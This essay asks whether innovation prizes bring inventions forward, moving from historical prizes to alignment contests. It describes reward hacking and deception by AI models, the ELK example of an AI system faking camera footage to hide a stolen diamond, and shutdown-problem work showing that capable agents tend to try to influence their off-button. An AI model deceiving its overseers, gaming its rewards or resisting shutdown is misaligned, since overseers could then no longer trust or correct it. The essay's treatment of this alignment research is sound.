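Company safety teams are the most likely to solve problems that affect their own products. A company whose model flatters users or is vulnerable to jailbreaks has commercial reasons to fix the problem, and its staff have access to the model. Academics have reason to work on problems that lead to publications, which favours those with established benchmarks. Public programmes also fund work that companies might neglect. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in 2025.

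These groups still leave a lot undone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the number of human researchers limits progress in alignment, and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, many good ideas have nobody working on them even at a leading company, and a prize that drew new people to one of them could save a lot of time. Near-simultaneous discoveries, such as the one involving sparse autoencoders, may only show that researchers crowd into a few popular directions.

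Wen and colleagues built AI agents to do alignment research. They gave the agents an open problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The goal was to close the performance gap between a model trained that way and one trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

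### AI agents as competitors

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with the kind of people who might enter a prize contest. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model.

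Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. A method failed if it significantly worsened the model's general abilities.

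For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 percent.

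Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every test. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. In a real contest, entrants would have weeks to improve their methods and could use agents themselves. However, the agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

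The improvements varied a lot by type of failure. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents closed 96 percent of the gap on reward hacking but only 26 percent on sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

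The main competitor to a prize on this kind of problem may now be someone with a computing budget. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, plus the computing for training. Chen and colleagues have published their code. A three-month contest to reduce sycophancy on fixed benchmarks would therefore probably save no time if a company was already planning to run the agents. If nobody was planning to, the contest could still help, but paying someone to run them would be quicker and cheaper.

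Other organisations will probably build such agents soon, though the published examples are weak evidence of that. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) already described an agent that fixes safety failures. But all three projects involved Anthropic's fellowship programme and share several authors, so they don't show how long the field would have taken to build such agents without Anthropic.

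A prize could save more time on the parts of the work that agents can't yet do quickly. Chen and colleagues note that the agents have nothing to optimise until someone has noticed a failure and built a way to measure it. A prize for a good test of a failure nobody can yet measure might therefore bring the fix forward more than a prize for the fix itself. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment take much longer than half an hour.

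Prizes might also attract approaches that the agents would miss. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, already dominant in the literature. But human entrants won't necessarily be more original. When Chen and colleagues had agents keep only methods that an AI judge considered new enough, the winning sycophancy method scored 64 out of 100 for novelty, up from 39, while the human ideas scored 36.

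## Did past prizes bring inventions forward?

Three reviews have looked for evidence that prizes lead to innovation that would not otherwise have happened, and found very little. Gök (2013), in *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, written for the British innovation foundation Nesta, found only a few evaluations that looked at innovation output, and even those rarely examined whether the innovation would have happened anyway. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found just one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause innovation. They have medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation, but don't think the evidence supports using inducement prizes indiscriminately.

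Challenge Works, which runs prizes itself, is more enthusiastic in its July 2026 review. It calls prizes "a proven tool to spur innovation" in the opening lines, but concedes a few pages later that robust evidence is lacking and that only a limited number of studies have a convincing counterfactual. The concession is more credible than the opening claim, because an organisation that has designed and delivered over 100 prizes would have every reason to report better evidence if it existed.

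Modern prizes are the least studied. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, Sigurdson (2021) found in a doctoral thesis no rigorous quantitative work on how large modern inducement prizes affected innovation beyond the winning solution. Most of the better evidence is about Victorian farm machinery, Japanese competitions and science medals.

### Studies with a comparison group

Two of the main studies with a comparison group count patents, and a third counts papers and researchers. They measure how much people produced and what they worked on, but none directly measures how much sooner an invention arrived.

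The one study of inducement prizes, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), covers the Royal Agricultural Society of England's shows from 1839 to 1939. The society usually announced its prizes a year before each show, tested the machines that inventors brought, and gave the best ones money or medals. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them to British patents. They then examined how entries and patents in each of twelve categories of machinery changed with the awards on offer.

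Doubling the number of awards brought in 33 percent more entrants, according to Challenge Works' summary. Kudymowa and colleagues quote one estimate in which an additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents. Brunt and colleagues also looked separately at 1856 to 1872, because the Society might have offered prizes for machines that were already improving fast. In those years the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery in a fixed order, which is unlikely to have matched when inventions would have appeared anyway. The effects of money prizes and gold medals were even larger.

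This study comes closest to measuring timing, because British patents carry the date of application. Among patented entries, inventors had applied in the year of the show for 29 percent of the non-winners and 16 percent of the winners. Brunt and colleagues take this peak as a sign that inventors responded quickly. But under an Act of 1851, an inventor who exhibited an unpatented machine could still patent it by applying within six months of the show. That rule alone would lead to many applications in the show year, no matter when the inventors had built their machines.

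The rotation years have a similar problem. An inventor who knew that reapers would have their turn next year might hurry to finish a better reaper in time, or might have one ready and hold it back. Either would move patents into the prize year from the years around it, so the prize would seem to have a large effect even if the total number of inventions stayed the same. A dip in patents after the prize year would suggest that inventors had hurried, and a dip before it would suggest that they had waited. Waiting was a concern at the time. In 1868 the Society's own journal carried a complaint that the public might not hear of an improvement for two years because it wasn't that machine's year for trial.

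Brunt and colleagues also checked whether inventors had merely switched categories. They found no significant sign of this, and in their 2011 paper they concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in innovation. In the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), however, they wrote that it could explain part of the increase. Kudymowa and colleagues believe the effect on patents was positive, but doubt that we can learn much from it about modern prizes for other technologies.

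The Society's gold medal for a machine that binds cut corn into sheaves came after the main invention. In 1876 its representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia saw that Cyrus McCormick's American harvesters could already bind sheaves automatically. The Society then offered the medal, decided in 1877 that no machine was good enough, and gave it to an improved McCormick machine in 1878. The offer may have hastened the improvements, or the machine's arrival in England, but not the invention of the binder.

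Nicholas (2013), in *Hybrid Innovation in Meiji, Japan*, studied prizes in Japan, which introduced patents in 1885 and had awarded 1.2 million prizes at 8,503 competitions by 1911. Most carried no money. Using distant prefectures without prizes as controls, Nicholas found that prizes strongly increased patenting, especially in less developed prefectures, and that technical knowledge spread to neighbouring prefectures. Kudymowa and colleagues add that the effect appeared only in the less technologically developed areas and that the estimates were imprecise. The competitions may plausibly have helped known techniques reach poorer regions sooner, which would have sped up the spread of technology more than its invention.

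The largest study, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), examined recognition prizes. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, it covered 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, across 11,000 research topics. It matched each topic whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics that had no prizewinner, and compared how they changed after the award. Over the following five to ten years, the prizewinning topics had 40 percent more publications and attracted 37 percent more new researchers than the others.

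If useful results came in proportion to publications, a 40 percent increase in publications would shorten the average wait for the next result by 29 percent. That is probably an overestimate, because committees may choose topics that experts can already see are about to grow, and matching on past growth can't fully correct for that. A medal can probably still draw researchers to a topic, but perhaps at the expense of neighboring topics. Kudymowa and colleagues cite a related study in which scientists working close to a prizewinner lost citations after the award, and the extra attention to the winner made up for that loss only in neglected fields.

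### The longitude reward

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. In the popular story, the prize led John Harrison, a clockmaker, to solve a problem that astronomers had failed to solve. He built a clock that kept accurate time on a moving ship, so sailors could work out how far east or west they were by comparing the time at their port of departure with the local time.

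People had been trying to solve the problem for more than a century by then. The economic historian Zorina Khan notes in *Inventing Prizes* (2015) that Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered money for a solution and eventually given up. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) explains that navigators already knew the main methods in principle, which used an accurate clock, the position of the moon or the variation of the compass, but nobody could make any of them work well enough at sea. The reward came about because William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton lobbied for it, hoping to win it with their own scheme, which involved fireworks launched from anchored ships.

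For the next 23 years, the officials in charge of the reward turned down over a hundred poor proposals one by one and never formally met. They first met to give Harrison money from a much smaller budget for developing promising ideas. He had already been working on clocks for more than a decade, and such payments supported him for the next three decades. Works in Progress concludes that the officials had become something like a modern research agency, and that these grants did far more than the main reward. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* that the Board only really came into being between the early 1760s and 1773, so "agency" may be too strong a word for the early years.

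Harrison's closest rival was the German mathematician Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon's movements let sailors find their longitude. The tables reached Britain in 1755. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne tested them on a voyage to St Helena in 1761, the same year that Harrison's marine watch left for its first trial at sea. He found them reliable, and they were much cheaper than a clock. Without Harrison, navigators would still have had a workable method at about the same time.

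The £20,000 probably had little to do with Mayer's work either. He was born nine years after Parliament offered it, and he sent his tables to Britain only after his friends kept urging him to. The reward may have turned Harrison's attention to sea clocks, but too little is known of his early life to say. The best argument that the 1714 Act sped up progress is that Harrison could not have finished his clocks without grants, and that the Board later paid to calculate and publish the lunar tables every year. The Act led to both kinds of funding, but they were push funding rather than prize money.

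### The Ansari X Prize

In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for flying a private three-person spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan and the financier Paul Allen won it in October 2004. According to Challenge Works, the 26 competing teams spent over $100 million in total. Kudymowa and colleagues quote another estimate of 40 times the prize money, or $400 million, and say they haven't checked either figure.

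If the lower estimate is right, the average team spent nearly $4 million for a 1 in 26 chance of winning $10 million, which is worth less than $400,000. So most teams must have had other reasons to take part. Kay (2011), as summarised by Challenge Works, found that publicity, reputation and the potential market often mattered more to the teams than the cash. The motive affects additionality, because a team that hoped to sell flights had a reason to build a spacecraft even without a prize, while a team that wanted the contest's publicity did not.

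Kay concluded that the prize sped up work that was already under way. By contrast, the later Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, with $2 million in prizes, started work in a narrow area where nobody had been active. These conclusions come from interviews, questionnaires, observation and documents, without a control group, and participants aren't neutral judges of what a contest achieved.

None of the other 25 teams was close. The next privately built craft to take people to the edge of space was SpaceShipTwo in December 2018, a larger successor to Rutan and Allen's SpaceShipOne. Without Rutan and Allen, the first such flight might have come 14 or more years later. But the prize deserves credit for that time only to the extent that, without it, they would have flown later or not at all. Prizes are supposed to attract newcomers, and eighteen of the teams were new to the field, but Rutan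 had been designing aircraft for decades. The newcomers could have changed the date only by making him hurry. The deadline may also have made him hurry, since the offer was due to expire at the end of 2004.

Williams points out that the prize rewarded a demonstration of feasibility, not a technology ready for wide use. Virgin Galactic signed a $250 million contract with the winners soon afterwards, but didn't fly paying passengers until well over a decade later. Even if the prize brought the first flight forward by five years, it may have brought regular flights forward by much less.

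### The DARPA Grand Challenge

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, and five vehicles finished a course of similar length. A Stanford team won, 11 minutes ahead of one from Carnegie Mellon University.

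The 11-minute gap only shows how fast the vehicles drove, since every team had to be ready on the same day. But four other vehicles also finished, so a vehicle would have completed the course that day even without Stanford. If the Grand Challenge saved time, it did so by speeding up the whole group.

The progress between the two races is the best evidence that the prize sped up work on driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, but five finished the second, 19 months later. Many teams had only about a year to build a vehicle from scratch for the first race, though, so some of the improvement probably came from finishing that work. Some groups also had a long head start. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98 percent of the way, although a person worked the pedals. Research on driverless vehicles would have continued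 without the races, but nobody knows how quickly.

Sigurdson's thesis is the only study of the Grand Challenge in these reviews that has a comparison group. It covers more than 1,600 scientists, both participants and non-participants. Over the ten years after the prize, participants had 31 percent more distinct coauthors per year than similar non-participants, and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. But people who join a large team project may be about to collaborate more anyway. Kudymowa and colleagues also say it isn't clear how having more coauthors affects the amount or quality of innovation.

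Challenge Works also credits the contest with helping to identify breakthrough technologies such as the Kalman filter, a method of estimating position from noisy sensor readings. Rudolf Kálmán published the method in 1960, so the contest can't have brought its invention forward. But dozens of teams at once could learn from the contest which known methods worked on a real vehicle in the desert, and avoid spending years on the others. In a field with many possible approaches, that knowledge might be more useful than the winning vehicle.

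### Prizes that nobody won

Longitude, Ansari and the Grand Challenge are famous because somebody succeeded. Khan criticizes prize histories for being told from the winners' side, and says an assessment has to include the failures "to avoid a selection bias". Between its founding and 1820, the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry offered 184,000 francs in prizes but paid out only 41.6 percent. Some of its prizes never attracted an entry. It withdrew others because somebody elsewhere had already solved the problem, which is direct evidence that those results didn't need the prize.

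Khan gives many more examples. In 1777 London's Society of Arts offered a gold medal for a way to measure sweetness, and nobody ever tried to win it. A French prize of 100,000 francs for a way to cure or prevent cholera remained largely unspent well into the twentieth century. More recently, the $30 million Google Lunar X Prize ran for about ten years without a winner.

Modern lists of prizes can easily leave out unclaimed ones. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), an admittedly incomplete survey, has eight rows, each with at least one winner. It records the longitude reward as awarded to Harrison, with an end date of 1735, but according to Khan, nobody ever officially won it.

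Khan also argues that prizes often went to the wrong people. The Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with valuable ideas took out patents and those with minor ones applied for prizes. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* reports that the Society's prizes were negatively related to the areas where important technology later appeared. Khan's *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* found that awards at American industrial fairs were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. If inventors can't tell what will win, a prize gives them little reason to finish an invention sooner.

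Works in Progress explains the Society's rule very differently, though it doesn't mention Khan. It says the Society excluded patented inventions to avoid paying for things that the patent system would have produced anyway. The Society instead rewarded inventions that saved lives but made little money, such as a lifeboat and a device that could replace the children who cleaned chimneys. If this account is right, it would be unfair to criticise the Society for having no steam engines on its list.

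This is a good reply to the criticism that the Society rewarded minor inventions, but it doesn't show that the prizes sped up those inventions. Works in Progress itself describes Henry Greathead, who received the lifeboat award, as one of several inventors of the lifeboat. He also received a bounty for an unsolicited invention, so the Society paid him after the work was done.

Burrell and Kelly (2022), in *Innovation Policy and Chronic Emergencies*, defend British rewards on the grounds that they helped create a culture of innovation. They say that the longitude reward was untypical, and that the state mostly paid inventors after the invention, without having set a goal. They count about thirty parliamentary payments to individuals between 1730 and 1840, worth over £200,000 in total, including £30,000 to Edward Jenner for the smallpox vaccine. The rewards may have had that effect on culture,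 but a list of payments includes only the winners, so it can't show how many people started work in the hope of being paid.

Kudymowa and colleagues reply to Khan more directly. They point out that inventors today can usually have both a patent and a prize, so good inventors have less reason to stay away, and they take the historical failures as a reason to design prizes carefully. The point about patents is fair, but their reply doesn't answer the criticism about unclaimed prizes, which matters most for estimating a speed-up. If six in ten prizes save no time, a funder who looks only at the other four will expect the next prize to save two and a half times as much time as the average prize does.

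### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Within three years, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, a 1904 question about which three-dimensional shapes are equivalent to a sphere. The timing is consistent with the prize having sped up the proof, but doesn't show that it did.

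But Perelman declined the money when the institute awarded it in 2010, as he had declined the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, four years earlier. He had been thinking about the problem since the 1990s, using a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982. He also never submitted the proof to a journal, although the prize rules called for publication. There is little sign that the $1 million changed anything he did. Other mathematicians were pursuing Hamilton's approach and might eventually have found a proof, but that matters only for estimating how much time Perelman saved, which is a separate question from whether the prize saved any.

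The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, took much longer. In 2022 AI Impacts still listed it as unsolved, along with five of the other six problems. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, 26 years after the institute made its offer. The offer had not become any more generous, so it can't explain that date. By AI Impacts' figures, $1 million in 2000 was worth $1.7 million in 2022 money, which means inflation had reduced the prize's value by about 40 percent by 2022. The relevant change was that AI had become better at mathematics.

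The prize could still have helped by leading mathematicians to do earlier work that the proof needed, or by encouraging people with capable AI systems to try this problem before others. Neither seems likely to have made much difference. The Riemann hypothesis was already on David Hilbert's list of problems in 1900, and generations of mathematicians had worked on it without a prize. For a company developing advanced AI, $1 million is trivial compared with the publicity from such a proof. The prize might do more for the less famous problems on the prize's list, which few people outside mathematics would otherwise have heard of.

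## Did prizes for alignment ideas produce work that would not have happened?

The field's early prizes relied on experts to pick the best entries, because an idea for aligning an AI system can't be checked the way a mathematical proof or a spacecraft's altitude can. Four of these contests, held between 2017 and 2023, drew about 550 entries and paid out about $625,000. Many entrants publicly discussed why they took part, which makes it easier than usual to guess what they would have done without the money.

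### Falling entries in the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize lost most of its entrants within a year, even as the money paid out per entry rose more than fivefold.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
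| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize awarded $60,000 in total. NunoSempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but that must be a mistake, because its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000, as do the individual awards the organisers announced.

Some of the fall in entries may be due to changes in how they were counted. In the comments under the first announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, two people submitted seven texts between them for the second round. The organisers counted participants in the third round and asked each person for a single entry in the fourth. Still, the organisers themselves saw a real drop. When announcing the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) extended it to the end of the year because they thought two and a half months might have been too short, but the extra time brought in no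 more people.

Mowshowitz and colleagues ended the prize in January 2019, saying that it had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in its current form. In the comments, Vladimir Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, said the prize offered little money or prestige. He thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He considered prestige a stronger incentive, but expected it to shrink as entries fell, which would reduce entries further. He said ten times the money might have helped, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. He also said it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing.

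One reader objected that entries should level off, since each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. The odds did improve: four of the ten entries won something in the last round, compared with about one in seven in the first two. But better odds on a small sum may not matter much. A member of LessWrong's staff said he hadn't entered because he didn't expect to produce anything good enough in less than about a month. Even in the last round, the average payment per entry was $2,000, and nobody could have known beforehand that the organisers would pay out twice the minimum they had promised.

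### Who won, and what they were doing already

The money went mostly to people who were already working on alignment. Three people, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, won or shared eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000. Garrabrant and Kosoy worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. In the fourth round, Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski shared a first prize for a series of posts presenting MIRI's own research on agents that are part of the world they reason about. They very likely would have written the series without the prize.

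One entrant suspected that about thirty people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another reader had stopped thinking about the prize, and said it had come to feel like a reward for the best recent work, which would have happened anyway, rather than an incentive to do new work.

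For the professionals, the prize seems to have changed what they wrote up more than what they studied. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which won first prize in the third round, was evidently the essay whose author thought it would otherwise have been much delayed or never written. Kosoy explained that she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but the prize seemed a suitable occasion for a piece that had none. She had already won two prizes for technical work in the same area, so the research was under way, and the prize probably got her to explain it to other people sooner. The organisers valued that explanation, calling the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

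Garrabrant said the prize led him to finish a post he had left in a drafts folder, and that finishing it started him writing in public and caused the posts he had written since. David Manheim worked with him to formalise the post into a paper, which Manheim nominated for the second round. If Garrabrant was right about the prize's effect on him, $5,000 brought forward the publication of a whole series of ideas. But he was already a MIRI researcher, so his colleagues would probably have heard the ideas anyway, and the gain was that everyone else heard them sooner.

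Turner is the best example of a newcomer who did well. In the third round he won $2,500 for two posts on how to stop an AI system from causing side effects. He was then a student working on molecule design, and spent five to ten hours a week on alignment in his spare time. He had developed the first post's idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and extended it for a statistics course. A comment from Demski prompted the second post, which took Turner about 13 hours. The application, the course and the comment explain the work quite well without the prize. Turner won $7,500 in the next round for a more developed method, later published it at academic conferences, and made a career in alignment research.

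Only one person in these discussions described hurrying because of the prize. Charlie Steiner, who was reading philosophy on how words refer to things, said in early 2018 that he would "err on the side of rushing a little (prize working as intended)". Slepnev told him to hurry up. A deadline can get someone to write up an idea they already have, but Steiner reported some weeks later that his reading had led nowhere and that the work would be ready when it was ready.

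Several entries were finished before their authors could have known about the round they entered. Alexey Turchin, for example, asked whether he could submit a paper that was already due to appear in a book, and Slepnev accepted it.

### Should the organisers have waited longer?

The main reply to these complaints was that the prize had ended too early to show whether it worked. One reader agreed that giving prizes to top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, taken alone, "clearly burning cash", but thought the purpose was to change what people expect. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, early prizes will go to those who are already good. Others will work to become good only once they believe the money will keep coming, which could easily take more than a year. The reader wanted organisers to commit in advance to giving prizes for a substantial time, and acknowledged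 that this would be expensive.

The argument is reasonable, but the prize never tested it. The prize lasted 14 months, and at each announcement the organisers promised at most one more round. Anyone who wanted to spend six months developing an idea could not be sure there would still be a prize when they finished. Turner went from spare-time work to a first prize within a year, which roughly fits the argument, though he had other reasons to keep going.

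Someone responding to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's (2018) announcement of the second round's winners defended the prize differently. They argued that if the aim is to raise the prestige of AI safety work, it doesn't matter whether the prize caused the winning entries, as long as people trust the judges to reward useful work. Two winners' reactions suggest that recognition did matter to entrants. Tom Everitt said it was more important than the money, and John Maxwell found thoughtful comments almost more rewarding than the money. But prestige could speed up research only by attracting people or effort later, and the number of entries was falling.

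Slepnev changed his mind after hearing from Turner and others in the discussion. He concluded that a prize for the best work probably wasn't the best use of the money, and that bringing more people into the field would be better. He thought beginners need gradual rewards rather than one chance at a large one, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. His fellow organiser Zvi Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month. A reader who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

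### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, who had funded the AI Alignment Prize, was behind a much larger contest in early 2022, this time on a single problem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit he had founded, had just published a report on the problem.

The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a long, complicated series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would make the video look good without protecting the diamond, such as letting a thief take it and feeding the camera a false image. To predict that false image correctly, the model must have some internal representation of what happened to the camera, but a person who sees only the video can't tell that the image is false.

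One way to get that information is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only provide training answers for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates the model's internal representation gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when something has happened that people can't detect, so nobody can correct the wrong one. Solving ELK requires a training method that produces the reporter that translates, not the one that predicts human beliefs.

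Entrants had to propose a method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists the ways earlier methods could fail. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived all of them, so that ARC had to think of a new hypothetical case to defeat it. A proposal could therefore win even if it didn't work. ARC reserved $50,000 for an idea it hadn't already considered that was either promising enough or would take a new idea to defeat.

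The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the top prize of $50,000, which under the contest's rules means that none was both new to ARC and good enough to earn it. ARC continued to treat the contest's problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), as unsolved, and its next major paper was about a different open problem that had become central to its approach.

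The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, and that the number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and they converged more than ARC had expected. About 90 percent of the entries fell into a few families, each with a known way to fail. So the extra entrants probably saved little time, just as extra teams working on the same approach save little time in the race model.

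The contest's design probably made the entries more alike. ARC published worked examples, told entrants which directions it found most promising, and paid for good ideas even if it had already thought of them. These choices are better suited to teaching people a way of working than to finding an approach that nobody at ARC would have tried.

Alongside its contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made. In a comment on ARC's announcement of the first contest winners, one of the four guessed that they would have been half as likely to think of their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and so asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize. The quarter comes from the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he joins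 first, because the idea still needs the other person, and half the value if he joins second, which averages to a quarter.

Few people in the field have estimated a counterfactual like this, and this estimate measures the contribution of one public comment, not the prize. If comments like Viteri's often double someone's chance of having a good idea, a contest that led people to keep their thoughts private could easily do more harm than good, even counting the benefit of the prize money. ARC did post some ideas during the contest, along with cases where they failed.

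### Did the ELK prize find new researchers?

ARC had only a couple of researchers and was hiring at the time, and it hoped to find candidates among the entrants. It wasn't relying on the contest for a solution. According to the rules, a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. On this view, an entrant who repeated an idea ARC already had was showing promise, and the $274,000 let ARC see the work of well over a hundred possible researchers.

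Jacob Hilton is the clearest success. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $10,000 award to Hilton and a $5,000 award he shared with Holly Mandel. He later joined and came to lead ARC. But he was already a researcher at OpenAI, where Christiano had also worked until 2021, so ARC could probably have recruited him without a contest. The contest may have helped Hilton and ARC find out sooner that they wanted to work together.

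Hoagy Cunningham's ELK proposal was to train a reporter to be useful to a second AI system. In September 2023, Cunningham was the lead author of one of the two papers that introduced sparse autoencoders for language models. That paper is also about reading what a model represents internally, so ELK may have influenced the choice of topic. But even if Cunningham entered the field only because of the contest, the technique would probably have appeared without it, because Anthropic published the same technique 19 days later.

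The entrants also included people who didn't need the money. ARC would have awarded $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. He worked on the problem anyway and encouraged others to try it. He was drawn by the clearly written problem and its examples of good attempts, which ARC could have published without offering prizes. The prizes may still have drawn in other people. To find out, ARC could compare the later careers of people who narrowly won with those of people who narrowly missed, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

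### Newcomers and the shutdown problem

AI Alignment Awards, funded by Open Philanthropy, was designed for people who had never done alignment research. It announced two contests in late 2022. One was on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the *shutdown problem*, which is how to build an agent that lets people turn it off. The organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either problem, and a researcher who had worked on AI systems that accept correction agreed that almost nobody was studying that topic. In the simple race model, prizes can save the most time on neglected problems like these.

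Several researchers doubted that this contest would produce work that would not have happened otherwise. Entrants had to summarise their ideas in 500 words, and students would screen the entries if there were many. The researcher who had called the topic neglected said this was an essay contest, and calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. Another commenter pointed out that the four senior judges had hardly any first-author papers at the main machine learning conferences, and predicted that outsiders would conclude from this that nobody in mainstream research took alignment seriously. The organisers replied that they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers, and that the core problems were still too vague for precise grading.

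AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and in July 2023 awarded seven main prizes totalling $61,000. It reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 but listed six recipients, one of them anonymous. The organisers had been willing to pay up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, but the largest prize was $16,000. As with ELK, the judges found no entry they thought deserved the maximum.

The $16,000 went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, for an entry on the shutdown problem that grew into a substantial line of published work. Thornley wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and is otherwise competent. He proved two theorems that together show, roughly, that under some common assumptions about an agent's preferences, the more useful the agent is, the more often it will try to influence the button.

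One of those assumptions is *completeness*. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent, in which case even a slight improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposed dropping this assumption. His agent would have no preference between being shut down at different times, even if one of the outcomes were slightly improved. It should then be unwilling to sacrifice anything to make the button press come sooner or later. He suggested training such an agent by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing shorter and longer runs equally often.

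The judge Nate Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted it more distilled. Thornley published a paper on the theorems in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and that year he and several colleagues also trained simple agents in the way he had proposed. This is the best case for any of the four contests, because the entry led to a published result and then to an experiment, on a problem few others were working on. But in 2023 Thornley also held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which paid him to work on questions like this one whether or not he won. The fellowship therefore seems a more likely cause of the work than the chance of a prize. The contest deadline might have brought the first version forward by a few weeks or months.

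Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof about agents that are meant to be indifferent to being shut down. Snyder constructed a choice among four actions in which an agent that satisfies two harmless-sounding conditions must have circular preferences. The first condition is that, between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the better expected result. The second is that it prefers an action that gives a better result both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't. Soares expected the proof to be useful for testing other proposals, since each would have to violate one of the conditions. A result like this might well not have existed without the contest, though someone who needed it could probably have found it fairly quickly.

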